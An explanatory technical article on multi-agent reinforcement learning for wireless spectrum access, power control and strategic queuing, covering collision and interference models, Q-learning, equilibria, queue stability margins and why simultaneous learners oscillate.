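# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in wireless networks: why independent learners fail to coordinate and how joint behaviour can be made stable

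## Learning radios on a shared channel

Multi-agent reinforcement learning in wireless networks is the use of trial-and-error learning by several radios, access points or network controllers that share the same spectrum. Each device is an agent that chooses actions, such as a channel, a power level or whether to transmit at all, and learns from a numerical reward, such as 1 for every packet that gets through. The difficulty is that the agents learn at the same time. One radio's reward on a channel depends on what the others do there, while the others adjust their behaviour to rewards that depend on the first radio. Some groups of learning radios arrive at an orderly division of the spectrum. Others keep colliding, or end with one device holding the channel while the rest stay silent.

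Researchers have applied the method to spectrum access (which frequency channel to use), random access (when to transmit on a shared channel), power control and links between vehicles. A newer use is control of Open RAN, a design for mobile networks with open interfaces, through which outside firms can supply control programs known as xApps. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Applications of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Future Internet*, found that access and power control had drawn the most work. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, list many more applications in Open RAN, including traffic steering, energy saving and security, but most of the training still happens in simulators or emulators. A learning agent finds out which actions are bad by trying them, which can break service guarantees on a live network. Eldeeb and Alves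 (2026), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for 6G Communications*, likewise find that deployment has not moved beyond research settings.

### Why radios affect each other

A radio signal reaches every receiver in range, and each receiver picks up the sum of all signals on its frequency. Nearly all work on learning radios is based on two simplified models of this effect.

*Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Naparstek and Cohen, 2017) uses the collision model, with N radios and K non-overlapping channels. Time is divided into equal slots. In each slot, a radio picks one channel or stays silent. Its packet gets through only if no other radio picked the same channel; otherwise, all the packets on that channel fail. The only feedback the sender receives is whether its packet was acknowledged. Every radio can have its own channel and transmit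 in every slot if N is no larger than K, but some have to wait if N is larger.

With a single channel, the simplest scheme is slotted ALOHA, in which every radio transmits in each slot with the same probability p. The chance that exactly one of the N radios transmits is

$$N p (1-p)^{N-1},$$

which is largest at p = 1/N. Two radios then use half of the slots successfully and ten radios use 38.7%. As N grows, the figure falls towards 1/e, or 36.8%, the limit that Wojnar, Rusek and colleagues (2026), in *KISS*, take as the yardstick for their learning radios. (Without slots, the limit is half that, 18.4%.) At the slotted limit another 36.8% of slots pass in silence and 26.4% go to collisions. Radios that took turns could fill every slot, so there is a good deal to gain from coordination.

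In the interference model, overlapping signals slow each other down without necessarily destroying each other. Its central quantity is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR. For link i, meaning one transmitter and its intended receiver, Nasir and Guo (2018), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Power Allocation in Wireless Networks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{SINR}_i = \frac{g_{ii}\,p_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} g_{ji}\,p_j + \sigma^2},$$

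where $p_i$ is the power of transmitter i, $g_{ji}$ is the fraction of transmitter j's power that reaches receiver i, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. The link can then carry up to $B \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SINR}_i)$ bits per second over a bandwidth of B hertz. A transmitter's own power stands in the numerator of its own ratio and in the denominator of everybody else's.

Two interfering links can carry more data in total when one of them is silent. Suppose each link has a power of 1, a direct gain of 1 and noise of 0.1, and half of each transmitter's power leaks into the other receiver. With both on, each link has an SINR of 1.67 and carries 1.42 bits per second per hertz, for a total of 2.83. With one off, the other carries 3.46, but the silent link could raise its own rate from 0 to 1.42 by switching back on. If the leakage is only 0.05, both should transmit, and the total rises to 5.88. The best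 setting depends on gains that no single transmitter can measure, and Nasir and Guo note that finding the best powers for a whole network is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

Real devices often choose both a channel and a transmit power. *Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control in Wireless Interference Networks* (2021) combines the two models by letting every transmitter–receiver pair choose both, with interference only between pairs on the same channel. The collision model is the extreme case in which any other pair on the same channel reduces a pair's rate to zero.

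### How one radio learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to find a policy that maximises the total reward over time, with a reward t steps in the future weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Q-learning, one of the oldest and most common methods, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a): the discounted total to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step corrects one entry of the table:

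$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the estimate from the latest experience and the value previously in the table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the old value.

Consider a radio that chooses between two channels and earns 1 for an acknowledged packet and 0 otherwise. It has only one state, and its choice in one slot doesn't affect the next, so γ can be 0 and the update simplifies to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]. Suppose the estimates are 0.6 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2, and α is 0.2. The radio transmits on channel 1 and receives no acknowledgement, so the estimate for channel 1 drops to 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.48. This is below channel 2's 0.5, so the radio switches to channel 2 in the next slot. If the packet had been acknowledged,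 the estimate for channel 1 would have risen to 0.68 and the radio would have stayed. The radio also picks a channel at random in a small share ε of the slots, so that it keeps trying a channel even after a run of bad luck. This is called ε-greedy exploration.

If the only other user of the band is an old transmitter that occupies channel 1 in a random 20% of slots and channel 2 in 50%, the right values are 0.8 and 0.5. Q-learning can find them under conditions given in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024). The agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/k at the k-th trial of an action meets both requirements on the rates. A constant rate does not, though many practitioners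 use one because shrinking rates can make learning slow. Q-learning also needs the environment to follow fixed probabilities. If a second learning radio replaces the old transmitter, the 20% and 50% change as that radio learns. This change in one agent's environment, caused by other agents changing their policies, is called non-stationarity.

A table of values is practical for two channels and one state, but it becomes too large when a radio takes its last twenty slots into account, since three possible results per slot give about 3.5 billion histories. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates values even for histories the radio has never encountered. However, the table's convergence guarantee no longer holds.

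### Several radios at once

The partially observable stochastic game is the general model of several learning agents with limited views. The table below lists its parts alongside their counterparts in the single-channel network that Wojnar and colleagues simulated.

| Part of the game | Meaning | In the network of Wojnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, …, N | Those who choose | Radios on one slotted channel |
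| States S | The full situation, which no agent sees | The condition of all the radios and the channel |
| Actions $A_i$ | Agent i's options; one choice from each agent makes a joint action **a** | Transmit, or listen to the channel |
| Transitions P(s′ \| s, **a**) | How the joint action changes the state | Packets leave, new ones arrive |
| Observations $\Omega_i$, with probabilities $O_i$ | What agent i sees | Its own buffer, retransmissions, idle slots and last action, and what it heard on the channel |
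| Rewards $R_i$(s, **a**) | What agent i earns | +1 for a delivered packet, −1 for a collision, a growing penalty for sitting too long on a waiting packet |
| Discount factor γ | The weight of later rewards | The same for every radio |

Each agent's policy maps its own history of observations to probabilities over its actions, and the joint policy is the list of all the agents' policies. Because rewards and transitions depend on the joint action, a radio cannot work out the value of its own choice without some idea of what the others did, and it usually knows little about their actions. In the channel-choice model of Naparstek and Cohen, the hidden state a radio faces is the list of the other radios' choices, and it learns about them only from whether its own packet arrived. In the network of Wojnar and colleagues, a radio that transmits cannot listen in the same slot.

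Simpler models are special cases. If every agent sees the whole state, the game is a stochastic game, also called a Markov game. If there is only one state, it is a repeated game, the classical subject of game theory. In *Single and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for AI-Enabled Wireless Networks*, Feriani and Hossain (2020) argue that the main shortcoming of repeated games is that their environment does not change. The criticism is fair for radio, where buffers fill and signals fade. Still, a game with one state is enough to show most of the problems that arise between learners.

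The rewards may be individual, as in the table, or common, with every agent receiving the same number, such as the network's total throughput. Eldeeb and Alves say common rewards are more usual in wireless work. However, a common reward typically requires a central unit that tracks every agent's actions and reports the result back, whereas a radio can determine an individual reward from its own acknowledgements.

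### Who learns from what

In independent learning, each agent runs its own algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The radios of Wojnar and colleagues work this way, with no controller, shared parameters or control messages.

At the other extreme, central control uses one learner to collect all the observations and pick every agent's action. This learner in effect faces a single-agent problem, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten radios with five channels each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions, while an independent learner has only five actions to choose from.

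Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between the two: the agents pool information while they learn, then act separately. Naparstek and Cohen trained a neural network at a central unit this way. Each radio downloads the trained network, chooses channels using only its own acknowledgements, and needs a new download perhaps once every several weeks or months.

Independent learners can improve faster than a central learner that has more information. Albrecht and colleagues compared independent and central Q-learning on a small grid where two agents collect items, one of which they can only lift together. Both methods ended at the best joint policy, but the independent learners improved sooner because each had only 6 actions to explore per state, while the central learner had 36 joint actions. In Eldeeb and Alves's simulation of four access points serving 24 moving users, however,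 the jointly trained version of their algorithm beat the independent version on a score that combined total data rate with the rate of the worst-served users.

The main argument for independent learning in an operating network is that it avoids much of the communication and computation that the alternatives require. A central power controller needs the gain from every transmitter to every receiver. For 50 links, that is 2,500 values, which change as people move. Nasir and Guo point out that these measurements have to cross the network to the controller and may be out of date when they arrive, and that the controller's iterative calculation must then converge before it gives an answer. Zhang and Liang (2020) describe the same problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Power Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, for networks where different kinds of access point reuse one band. Joint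 training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Distributed Networks for 6G*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that relying heavily on a central server can still cause delay, congestion and difficulty scaling.

Ownership is the other obstacle, because rival operators and equipment vendors may be unable or unwilling to share their raw measurements with a common learner, a limit that Lu and colleagues stress for Open RAN. In an unlicensed band, such as those that Wi-Fi uses, there may be nobody to share them with, because anyone may switch on a compliant device and no one has authority over all the transmitters in a building. Even so, most of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed trained their agents jointly. Simulation probably explains part of this, since a simulator already holds every agent's data and can pool them with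 no extra effort.

### Two radios, two channels

The smallest useful example has two radios, A and B, and two channels. Each radio always has a packet to send, and in every time slot it picks a channel without knowing the other's choice. It earns a reward of 1 if it is alone on its channel and 0 if the two collide.

| Rewards (A, B) | B on channel 1 | B on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A on channel 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
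| A on channel 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The radios have no conflict of interest, since their rewards are equal in every cell, but they can still fail to coordinate. There are two perfect arrangements, one giving channel 1 to A and the other giving it to B. If each radio follows the arrangement that gives it channel 1, they collide. Feriani and Hossain use a similar game to show why agents with a shared goal still need to coordinate.

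The standard notion of a resting point for such a game is the Nash equilibrium: a joint policy from which no single agent gains by changing its own policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one, provided that agents may randomise. This game has three. To find them, let A use channel 1 with probability p and B with probability q. They avoid each other with probability

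$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = q + p(1-2q),$$

and this is also the average reward of each. If q is below one half, A does best with p = 1; if q is above one half, with p = 0. The same holds for B with the letters exchanged. Two equilibria follow at once, A on channel 1 with B on channel 2 and the reverse, and in both of them each radio earns 1 in every slot.

The third equilibrium is at p = q = ½, where each radio picks a channel at random. The radios collide in half of the slots, so each receives an average reward of ½, half of what it would get in either perfect arrangement. Neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, because against a partner that picks at random, channel 1, channel 2 and every mixture of the two give an average reward of ½.

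## What it means for a joint policy to be stable

Two radios that pick their channels at random are at an equilibrium, yet they waste half of their slots. Researchers use "stable" for at least five properties, so whether this counts as stable depends on which property they mean.

A joint policy has settled when learning no longer changes it. Separately, it is a Nash equilibrium when no radio could gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap is the most that any one radio could gain this way. It measures how far the joint policy is from an equilibrium, where the gap is zero.

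A joint policy performs well if its total throughput is close to the best achievable and the radios share it fairly. The usual measure for total throughput is the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. It is 2 in the two-radio game, where the best total is 2 packets per slot and the worst equilibrium, random choice, gives 1. Jain's index measures fairness. For rates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is $(\sum x_i)^2 / (n \sum x_i^2)$, which is 1 for equal shares and 1/n if one radio gets everything.

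Queues are bounded if the expected number of waiting packets always stays below some fixed number. A group of radios recovers if it returns to its earlier behaviour after a device joins, leaves or malfunctions.

The table gives verdicts on six joint policies for two radios. The first three verdicts assume that both radios always have something to send. The queue verdict assumes that a new packet reaches each radio in 40% of slots. The recovery verdict assumes that a new device replaces radio B, starts on A's channel and then follows B's rule.

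| Joint policy | Settled | Equilibrium | Good and fair | Bounded queues | Recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each radio keeps its starting channel for ever; A starts on 1, B on 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, endless collisions |
| Both pick at random in every slot | Yes | Yes | Fair, but half the best total | Yes | Yes |
| Both use channel 1 with probability 0.6 | Yes | No, Nash gap 0.12 | Fair, but 48% of the best total | Yes | Yes |
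| Only one channel; A always transmits, B never does | Yes | Yes | Best total, all of it A's | No | Yes, to the same arrangement |
| Both keep learning: 1,000 slots apart, 10 collisions, then apart with channels exchanged | No | Not during collisions | Yes, 99% of the best total | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the channel after a success, redraw at random after a collision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No column implies all the others. The case in the fourth row is the most troubling for an operator. The channel is never idle, and B gains nothing by transmitting, since its packets would only collide with A's. But B's backlog grows by 0.4 packets per slot and reaches 1.44 million packets after an hour of one-millisecond slots.

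The rule in the last row is a version of one that *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes for separating radios. Two colliding radios need two redraws on average to separate. The rule passes every test in the table, but only because the recovery test is mild. If a third radio joins, at least two of the three always share a channel and the redrawing never ends. A short calculation shows that the three radios together deliver 0.75 packets per slot while 1.2 arrive, so the queues grow even though the two channels could carry 2.

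### Why fixed-probability ALOHA is unstable

Users experience queues as delay. By Little's law, the average delay equals the average number of waiting packets divided by the arrival rate, so an average of 20 waiting packets at 0.4 arrivals per slot means an average wait of 50 slots. The delay therefore grows without limit if the backlog does.

Slotted ALOHA shows how a shared channel can fail at a load well below what it can carry. Suppose that new packets reach a very large population of radios at an average of λ per slot, and that every radio with a waiting packet transmits with the same fixed probability p. If n packets are waiting, the expected change in the backlog over one slot, its drift, is

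$$D(n) = \lambda - n p (1-p)^{n-1}.$$

The term after the minus sign is the chance of a success. If p = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, then with 10 packets waiting the chance of a success is 0.387, which is above the arrival rate, so the backlog shrinks on average. The drift is negative for every backlog from 5 to 18, so the number waiting usually hovers around 4 or 5. At 19 packets, however, the chance of a success drops to 0.285, below the arrival rate. From there, more waiting packets cause more collisions, which leave still more packets waiting.

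Eventually a run of bad luck carries the backlog past 18. It may fall back below 18 a few times, but once it is far enough above, it almost certainly won't return. From a backlog of 50, the radios can expect only about one more success in total, and from 100, about 0.01. The same happens for any fixed p and any positive λ, because the chance of a success tends to zero as n grows while arrivals continue, so a lighter load only delays the collapse.

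With a fixed number of radios, stability depends on that number. If ten radios each transmit with probability 0.1 and all have packets, each succeeds in 3.87% of slots, which is enough for arrivals of 3% per radio. If the same total load is spread over twenty radios with the same transmission probability, arrivals fall to 1.5% per radio but the success rate falls to 1.35%, so the queues grow without limit.

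The classical remedy is to lower p as the backlog grows. With p = 1/n, the drift is negative for every λ below the slotted limit of 36.8%. The radios have to estimate n from what they hear. A learning radio also adapts, but in response to its own rewards, and its queue is bounded only if those rewards lead it to the right adjustment.

### Selfish learners need spare capacity

*Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) analyses how much capacity such learners waste. The model has n queues and m servers, which in radio terms are transmitters with waiting packets and channels. In each slot, a packet reaches queue i with probability $\lambda_i$, and every non-empty queue sends its oldest packet to one server. Server j takes the oldest packet it receives and succeeds with probability $\mu_j$. Unserved packets return to their queues, and each sender learns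 only whether its own packet got through.

Unlike in the collision model, when several radios contend for a channel, one of them still gets to use it. A radio system behaves this way only if the receiver can pick out one signal from several, or if the radios settle priority before they send data. The guarantees below therefore don't carry over to plain ALOHA radios.

A central scheduler can keep the queues bounded if and only if, for every k, the sum of the k largest arrival rates is less than the sum of the k largest service rates (leaving aside some edge cases with rates of exactly 1). The condition must hold for every k because a queue can use only one server at a time. For example, a queue with arrival rate 0.6 grows without bound even if it has access to ten servers with success rate 0.5, whose total capacity is 5.

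Gaitonde and Tardos assume that the senders use no-regret learning. Regret is the number of packets a sender would have cleared by always using the best single server in hindsight, minus the number it did clear. With a no-regret algorithm, regret per slot tends to zero. Their theorem requires regret to be small with high probability over every sufficiently long window. Each sender's choices may depend on its past feedback and the age of its packets, but not on its queue length. Under these conditions, all queues stay bounded in expectation if the system would still be feasible for a central scheduler with every service rate cut to slightly less than half its value.

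The factor of two comes from considering two cases. Over a long window, either old packets occupy a server at least half of the time, or the server is free of them at least half of the time. In the second case, any queue that still holds old packets would have won the server in the free slots. Because the queue has almost no regret, it must have cleared about as many packets elsewhere. In both cases, old packets leave at a rate of at least about half the system's full capacity.

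A smaller margin of capacity over arrivals may not keep the queues stable. In one example, ten queues each receive 0.11 packets per slot and share ten servers with a total capacity of 1.81. One server always succeeds, and the other nine succeed with probability 0.09. If every queue uses the fast server, each clears 0.10 packets per slot, more than the 0.09 it would clear by switching. No queue has any regret, but the backlog grows because 1.1 packets arrive per slot and only one leaves. In similar examples with more queues, the backlog still grows even as the ratio of capacity to arrivals approaches 2.

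The result depends on servers giving priority to older packets. Gaitonde and Tardos show that when servers instead choose at random among the packets they receive, even a margin that grows like the cube root of the number of queues can be too small. Many lightly loaded queues can crowd the fast servers, so that a heavily loaded queue cannot catch up.

### What impatience costs

No-regret learners evaluate each slot separately, which is short-sighted in a queueing system because a packet that fails in one slot is older in the next and so has higher priority. *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) gives an example with two queues, each with arrival rate 0.51, and two servers with success rates 1 and 0.49. If both queues always use the fast server, each clears an average of 0.5 packets per slot and has no regret, but their combined backlog grows by one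 packet every 50 slots.

If one queue sends 5% of its packets to the slow server, the other keeps the fast server busy. When both queues are backlogged, they clear 1 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 1.0245 packets per slot, more than the 1.02 that arrive. The queue that uses the slow server also benefits, because its packets age and older packets win more often at the fast server. A no-regret learner would stop using the slow server, since it looks worse in any single slot.

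In the patient version of the game, each queue commits to fixed probabilities over the servers and tries to minimise the long-run growth of its oldest packet's age. Gaitonde and Tardos prove that every Nash equilibrium is stable with a capacity margin of e/(e−1), or about 1.58. This margin comes from random collisions. If n identical queues each send a packet to one of n identical servers chosen uniformly at random, a given server receives nothing with probability (1−1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1/e as n grows. For large n, about 63.2% of the servers are therefore in use, and 1/0.632 is about 1.58.

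Here, "stable" means that the age of the oldest packet, divided by the elapsed time, tends to zero. This is a weaker condition than stability in the theorem on no-regret learning. For example, a single queue with arrival and service rates both equal to one half is stable in this sense, although its expected length grows like the square root of time.

The result also concerns equilibria and does not supply an algorithm that reaches them. Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet (2021), in *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems*, found that patience alone may not be enough for learners. They used policy regret, which compares what a queue cleared with what it would have cleared under another fixed policy, including the effects on later slots. In their example, the queues spend part of each period sharing servers in pairs, which builds up a backlog, and the rest rotating in sync across separate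 servers. A queue that left this pattern to avoid sharing would collide with others during the rotation and end up worse off. No queue therefore has policy regret, yet the queues grow, with margins arbitrarily close to 2.

### A one-packet buffer changes the margin

Relays and access points can usually store a packet until they can pass it on. In *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025) gave each server room for one packet. A sender now earns its reward when the server accepts the packet, and a full server rejects new packets. Even this small buffer lets a single sender combine slow servers. If packets arrive at rate 1/2 and each server succeeds with probability 1/3, the sender can keep up by alternating between two servers, whereas no number of servers would be enough without buffers.

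Abel and colleagues proved that a threefold margin suffices if every arrival rate is below 1/2, with servers choosing at random among simultaneous packets and no timestamps. They also showed that less than a factor of two can fail. In October 2026 Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, closed the gap. If no queue's arrival rate exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$, the condition

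$$\sum_i \lambda_i < (1-\lambda_{\max}) \sum_j \mu_j$$

is enough for bounded queues whenever all senders have low regret with high probability, whatever rule the servers use to choose among packets. No smaller margin works in general. The factor $1/(1-\lambda_{\max})$ is 2 for arrival rates up to one half, and only 1.01 if each queue receives a packet in at most 1% of slots.

Setting random fluctuations aside, let b be the fraction of time for which the least busy server is full. A queue that always has packets could have used that server in the remaining slots, so if its sender has no regret, it clears at least 1−b packets per slot. If 1−b is larger than $\lambda_{\max}$, the longest queue shrinks. If it isn't, every server is full for at least a fraction $1-\lambda_{\max}$ of the time, and together the servers clear more packets than arrive. The proof uses a weighted sum of the total backlog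 and the longest queue, which falls in both cases.

Typical systems do better than these worst cases. Abel and colleagues simulated three learning queues and three servers with success rates 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 for 50,000 slots. The backlog grew in proportion to time only when arrivals exceeded about 90% of capacity. In every configuration they tried, the policies settled close to a Nash equilibrium, which the no-regret property alone does not guarantee.

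### Cooperation without messages

The senders can do without the extra margin if they all follow a prescribed algorithm. Sentenac and colleagues designed one, ADEQUA, for the model without buffers. It keeps all queues bounded whenever a central scheduler could, and the senders exchange no messages while it runs. Before it starts, they need the number of queues, a unique identity for each, a common clock and a shared seed for their random numbers.

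All senders use the shared seed to explore in the same slots and use what they know in the rest. In some exploration slots, they visit different servers to measure success rates. In others, two queues choose the same server, and each sends a packet only if one has just arrived. If both send, the server picks one at random. A packet from queue i then succeeds with probability $(1-\lambda_j/2)\bar\mu$, where $\bar\mu$ is the average service rate, so queue i can estimate the other queue's arrival rate $\lambda_j$ from its own successes. In the remaining slots, every sender calculates the same randomised timetable from its estimates and uses the shared random number to find its turn.

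Sentenac and colleagues compared ADEQUA with a standard no-regret algorithm, EXP3.P.1, on four queues and four servers. With one perfect server and three poor ones, and total capacity 1.25 times total arrivals, the queues of the selfish no-regret learners kept growing, while ADEQUA's peaked and then shrank. When capacity was 2.1 times arrivals, the queues were stable under both algorithms, and the no-regret learners reached stability sooner.

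ADEQUA learns slowly. The version covered by the theorem explores with probability $(N+K)t^{-1/5}$ in slot t, where N and K are the numbers of queues and servers. With four of each, it explores in every slot up to slot 32,768 and still about half the time by slot one million. The simulations used a faster schedule. The bound on queue length also contains a factor exponential in K², although the simulated queues stayed far below this bound.

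Freund, Lykouris and Weng (2022), in *Efficient decentralized multi-agent learning in asymmetric bipartite queueing systems*, replaced the shared timetable with an auction. Their senders need no identities or shared randomness, and a channel may be good for one sender and bad for another. The auction approximates MaxWeight, a classical central policy that assigns queues to servers (here, senders to channels) to maximise the sum of queue length times success rate. Each sender keeps a private price for every channel and requests the one where this product exceeds the price by the most. It submits that price as its bid, and the channel goes to the highest bidder. A sender that has had no success for a set number of slots raises its price or tries another channel. Senders with longer queues can bid higher, so they win the channels that matter most to them. Once each channel has at most one sender,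 the assignment stays fixed until the next auction.

For known success rates, Freund and colleagues prove a bound on the average queue length, weighted by arrival rates, that grows polynomially with the number of servers and only logarithmically with the number of queues. The bound requires a common clock, servers that honour bids, senders that don't cheat, and lower bounds, known in advance, on the spare capacity and on the non-zero success rates. Other versions of their algorithm learn the success rates, and one of these also handles queues that join and leave, as long as there is spare capacity in every slot and a limit on the number of queues.

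The constants in the proof are far from practical. For five queues and five servers, 10% spare capacity and success rates of at least one half, the prescribed period from one auction to the next is about 550 million slots, or more than six days at one millisecond per slot. The theorem does not cover shorter periods, but they may well work, and in simulations by Freund and colleagues the auction method converged faster than ADEQUA. They left open whether anything similar is possible when all colliding packets fail.

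### Listening first, and waiting for minutes

In carrier-sense multiple access (CSMA), which Wi-Fi uses in a modified form, radios avoid most collisions by listening before they transmit. In the standard mathematical model, each link waits for a random countdown to expire before transmitting, and pauses the countdown while a conflicting link is active. If transmissions last one unit of time on average and the countdown of link $i$ lasts $1/R_i$ on average, then the long-run fraction of time for which a given set of compatible links is active is proportional to the product of their $R_i$.

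Queue-based CSMA uses this formula. Each link shortens its countdown as its own queue grows, so the channel spends most of its time on sets of links with long queues, much as under MaxWeight but without a central scheduler. As Freund and colleagues recount, researchers proved such schemes throughput-optimal, meaning that they keep queues bounded whenever any schedule could. Early proofs assumed that countdowns change much more slowly than the channel's activity, but later ones dropped this assumption. However, the queues usually grow exponentially with the size of the network.

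An artificial example with two groups of four links shows why. Links in the same group don't interfere with each other, but each conflicts with all four in the other group. The group using the channel loses it only when all four of its links happen to be silent at once and a link from the other group starts transmitting before any of them resumes. The following figures come from the model, with the same R for every link and one-millisecond transmissions.

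| R | Share of time each link transmits | Average turn of one group |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45.0% | 0.56 seconds |
| 20 | 47.6% | 4.9 seconds |
| 100 | 49.5% | 8.7 minutes |

The links need short countdowns to get close to the ideal share of 50%, but short countdowns make it very rare for all the links to be silent at the same time. Turns also get longer as the groups grow. With six links in each group and R = 20, an average turn lasts 24 minutes. Every link gets its fair share in the long run, and Jain's index is 1, but a video call on a waiting link would have ended long before the link's turn came.

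*Temporal Starvation in CSMA Wireless Networks* (2010) calls such waits *temporal starvation* and distinguishes them from a link's long-run share being too small. Remedies for a small long-run share may not shorten the waits. In simulations of an 8 × 8 grid, an adaptive CSMA algorithm designed to maximise a measure of long-run throughput left links starving in turn, whether or not it had converged.

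## Why simultaneous learning may never settle

The long waits in CSMA arise even though every link follows a fixed rule. Learning radios also revise their rules, so their joint policy may keep changing even when some arrangement would work well for all of them.

### The assumption that fails

Of the conditions in Q-learning's convergence proof, a radio can meet those on exploration and learning rates whatever its neighbours do. The one that fails when others learn too is that the reward and the next state must follow fixed probabilities for any given state and action of the agent. With a single state, the expected reward of agent i for action a in slot t is

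$$\bar r_i(a,t) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}^{t}(a_{-i})\, R_i(a, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ lists one action for each of the other agents and $\pi_{-i}^{t}$ is the probability that they choose that combination. The rewards $R_i$ never change, but the probabilities do. In the two-radio game, channel 1 is worth 1 − q to radio A, where q is the probability that B uses it, so its value moves whenever B learns.

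In the proof, each reward is a noisy measurement of a fixed number, so the noise averages out. Suppose B uses channel 1 in 80% of slots while A tries it 1,000 times, and B then leaves the channel for good. With a learning rate of 1/k, A's estimate when B leaves is the average of all its rewards, about 0.2. A needs another 1,000 tries to raise the estimate to 0.6, although the channel is now always free. A constant rate of 0.2 would raise it from 0.2 to 0.91 in ten tries, but a single collision would then cut it by a fifth.

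If B's policy settled, A's environment would be stationary again and the guarantee would apply. But B's policy is sure to settle only if A's does.

### Two radios that switch together

If both radios start on channel 1, they collide and both move to channel 2, where they collide again and move back, and the cycle repeats forever. Q-learning can produce this cycle. Suppose two radios are identical to the one in the earlier Q-learning example, with estimates of 0.6 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2 and a learning rate of 0.2, and neither explores. The first collision lowers their estimates for channel 1 to 0.48, so both switch. The second lowers their estimates for channel 2 to 0.40, so both switch back, and the third lowers their estimates for channel 1 to 0.384. All the estimates fall towards zero, although each radio could earn 1 in every slot if they used different channels.

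Two radios with the same deterministic rule, starting estimates and feedback always make the same choice, so they never separate. Random switching can separate them. If each radio switches with probability s after a collision, they separate when exactly one of them moves, which has probability 2s(1−s). This probability is largest at s = ½, where separation takes two slots on average, compared with 5.6 at s = 0.9.

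The random choices in ε-greedy exploration also end the deadlock. With ε = 0.1 and two channels, each radio leaves its preferred channel in 5% of slots, so the two radios land on different channels in 9.5% of slots and escape after about ten slots. But once they separate, the same exploration makes them collide in 9.5% of slots unless ε shrinks.

Larger groups need more inertia, or a stronger tendency to stay put. Suppose 100 radios share two equally good channels, with 60 on channel 1 and 40 on channel 2. Each radio does better on the less crowded channel. If each of the 60 moves with probability 1/2, about 30 leave and the split becomes 30 to 70, which is worse. If each moves with probability 1/6, about 10 leave and the load is balanced.

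Taking turns works without any randomness. If A moves first, B is then alone and stays. The same holds more widely in congestion games, where how good a channel is depends on how many agents use it. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) recall in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* that these games always settle if exactly one agent at a time moves to a better action, but may not if several move at once.

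### Four networks that kept switching

*Implications of Decentralized Q-learning Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks* (Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues, 2017) simulated four networks in a symmetric grid, each with one access point and one receiver. Each network chose between two channels and four power levels, from 5 dBm (about 3 milliwatts) to 20 dBm (100 milliwatts). Its reward was its throughput as a share of what it would get at full power without interference. Every simulation ran for 10,000 rounds, and the averages cover the last 5,000 rounds of 100 runs.

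The best setting of the learning parameters gave an average total of 903 Mbps, or 80% of the 1,124 Mbps that the best joint action would achieve. But each network's throughput kept swinging. TCP, the protocol that sets the sending rate of much internet traffic, may react to these swings as if they were congestion and slow down.

One of the arrangements that Wilhelmi and colleagues list is a Nash equilibrium, although they attribute the swings to the absence of one. In this arrangement, all four networks transmit at 20 dBm, with networks 1 and 3 on one channel and networks 2 and 4 on the other. It maximises proportional fairness, the sum of the logarithms of the throughputs, and yields 891 Mbps in total, or about 223 Mbps per network.

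A network that lowered its power here would lose throughput, because its own signal would weaken while the interference it receives stayed the same. If it moved to the other channel, it would share with two networks instead of one. The network it shares with now must be the one that interferes with it least, since otherwise a different pairing would have scored better in this symmetric grid. Moving would therefore at least roughly double its interference, reducing its throughput by about 20 Mbps or more on a 20 MHz channel. Changing both channel and power would be worse still. No network gains by changing its own settings alone, so this arrangement is an equilibrium, and swapping the two channels gives another.

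The optimum of 1,124 Mbps, however, is not an equilibrium, because it requires two networks to transmit at only 5 dBm and either would gain by turning its power up. The learners' total throughput was 1.3% higher than at the equilibrium, but their behaviour was unsteady, which the learning rule can explain.

The best setting had a learning rate of 1, at which each update completely replaces the old value of the chosen action. A single good round on a channel can be enough to make a network switch. Each network also kept exploring to the end, choosing at random with probability 1/√t in round t, so in the second half of a run the four together experimented about once every 21 rounds. Lower learning and exploration rates reduced the swings, but also the total throughput.

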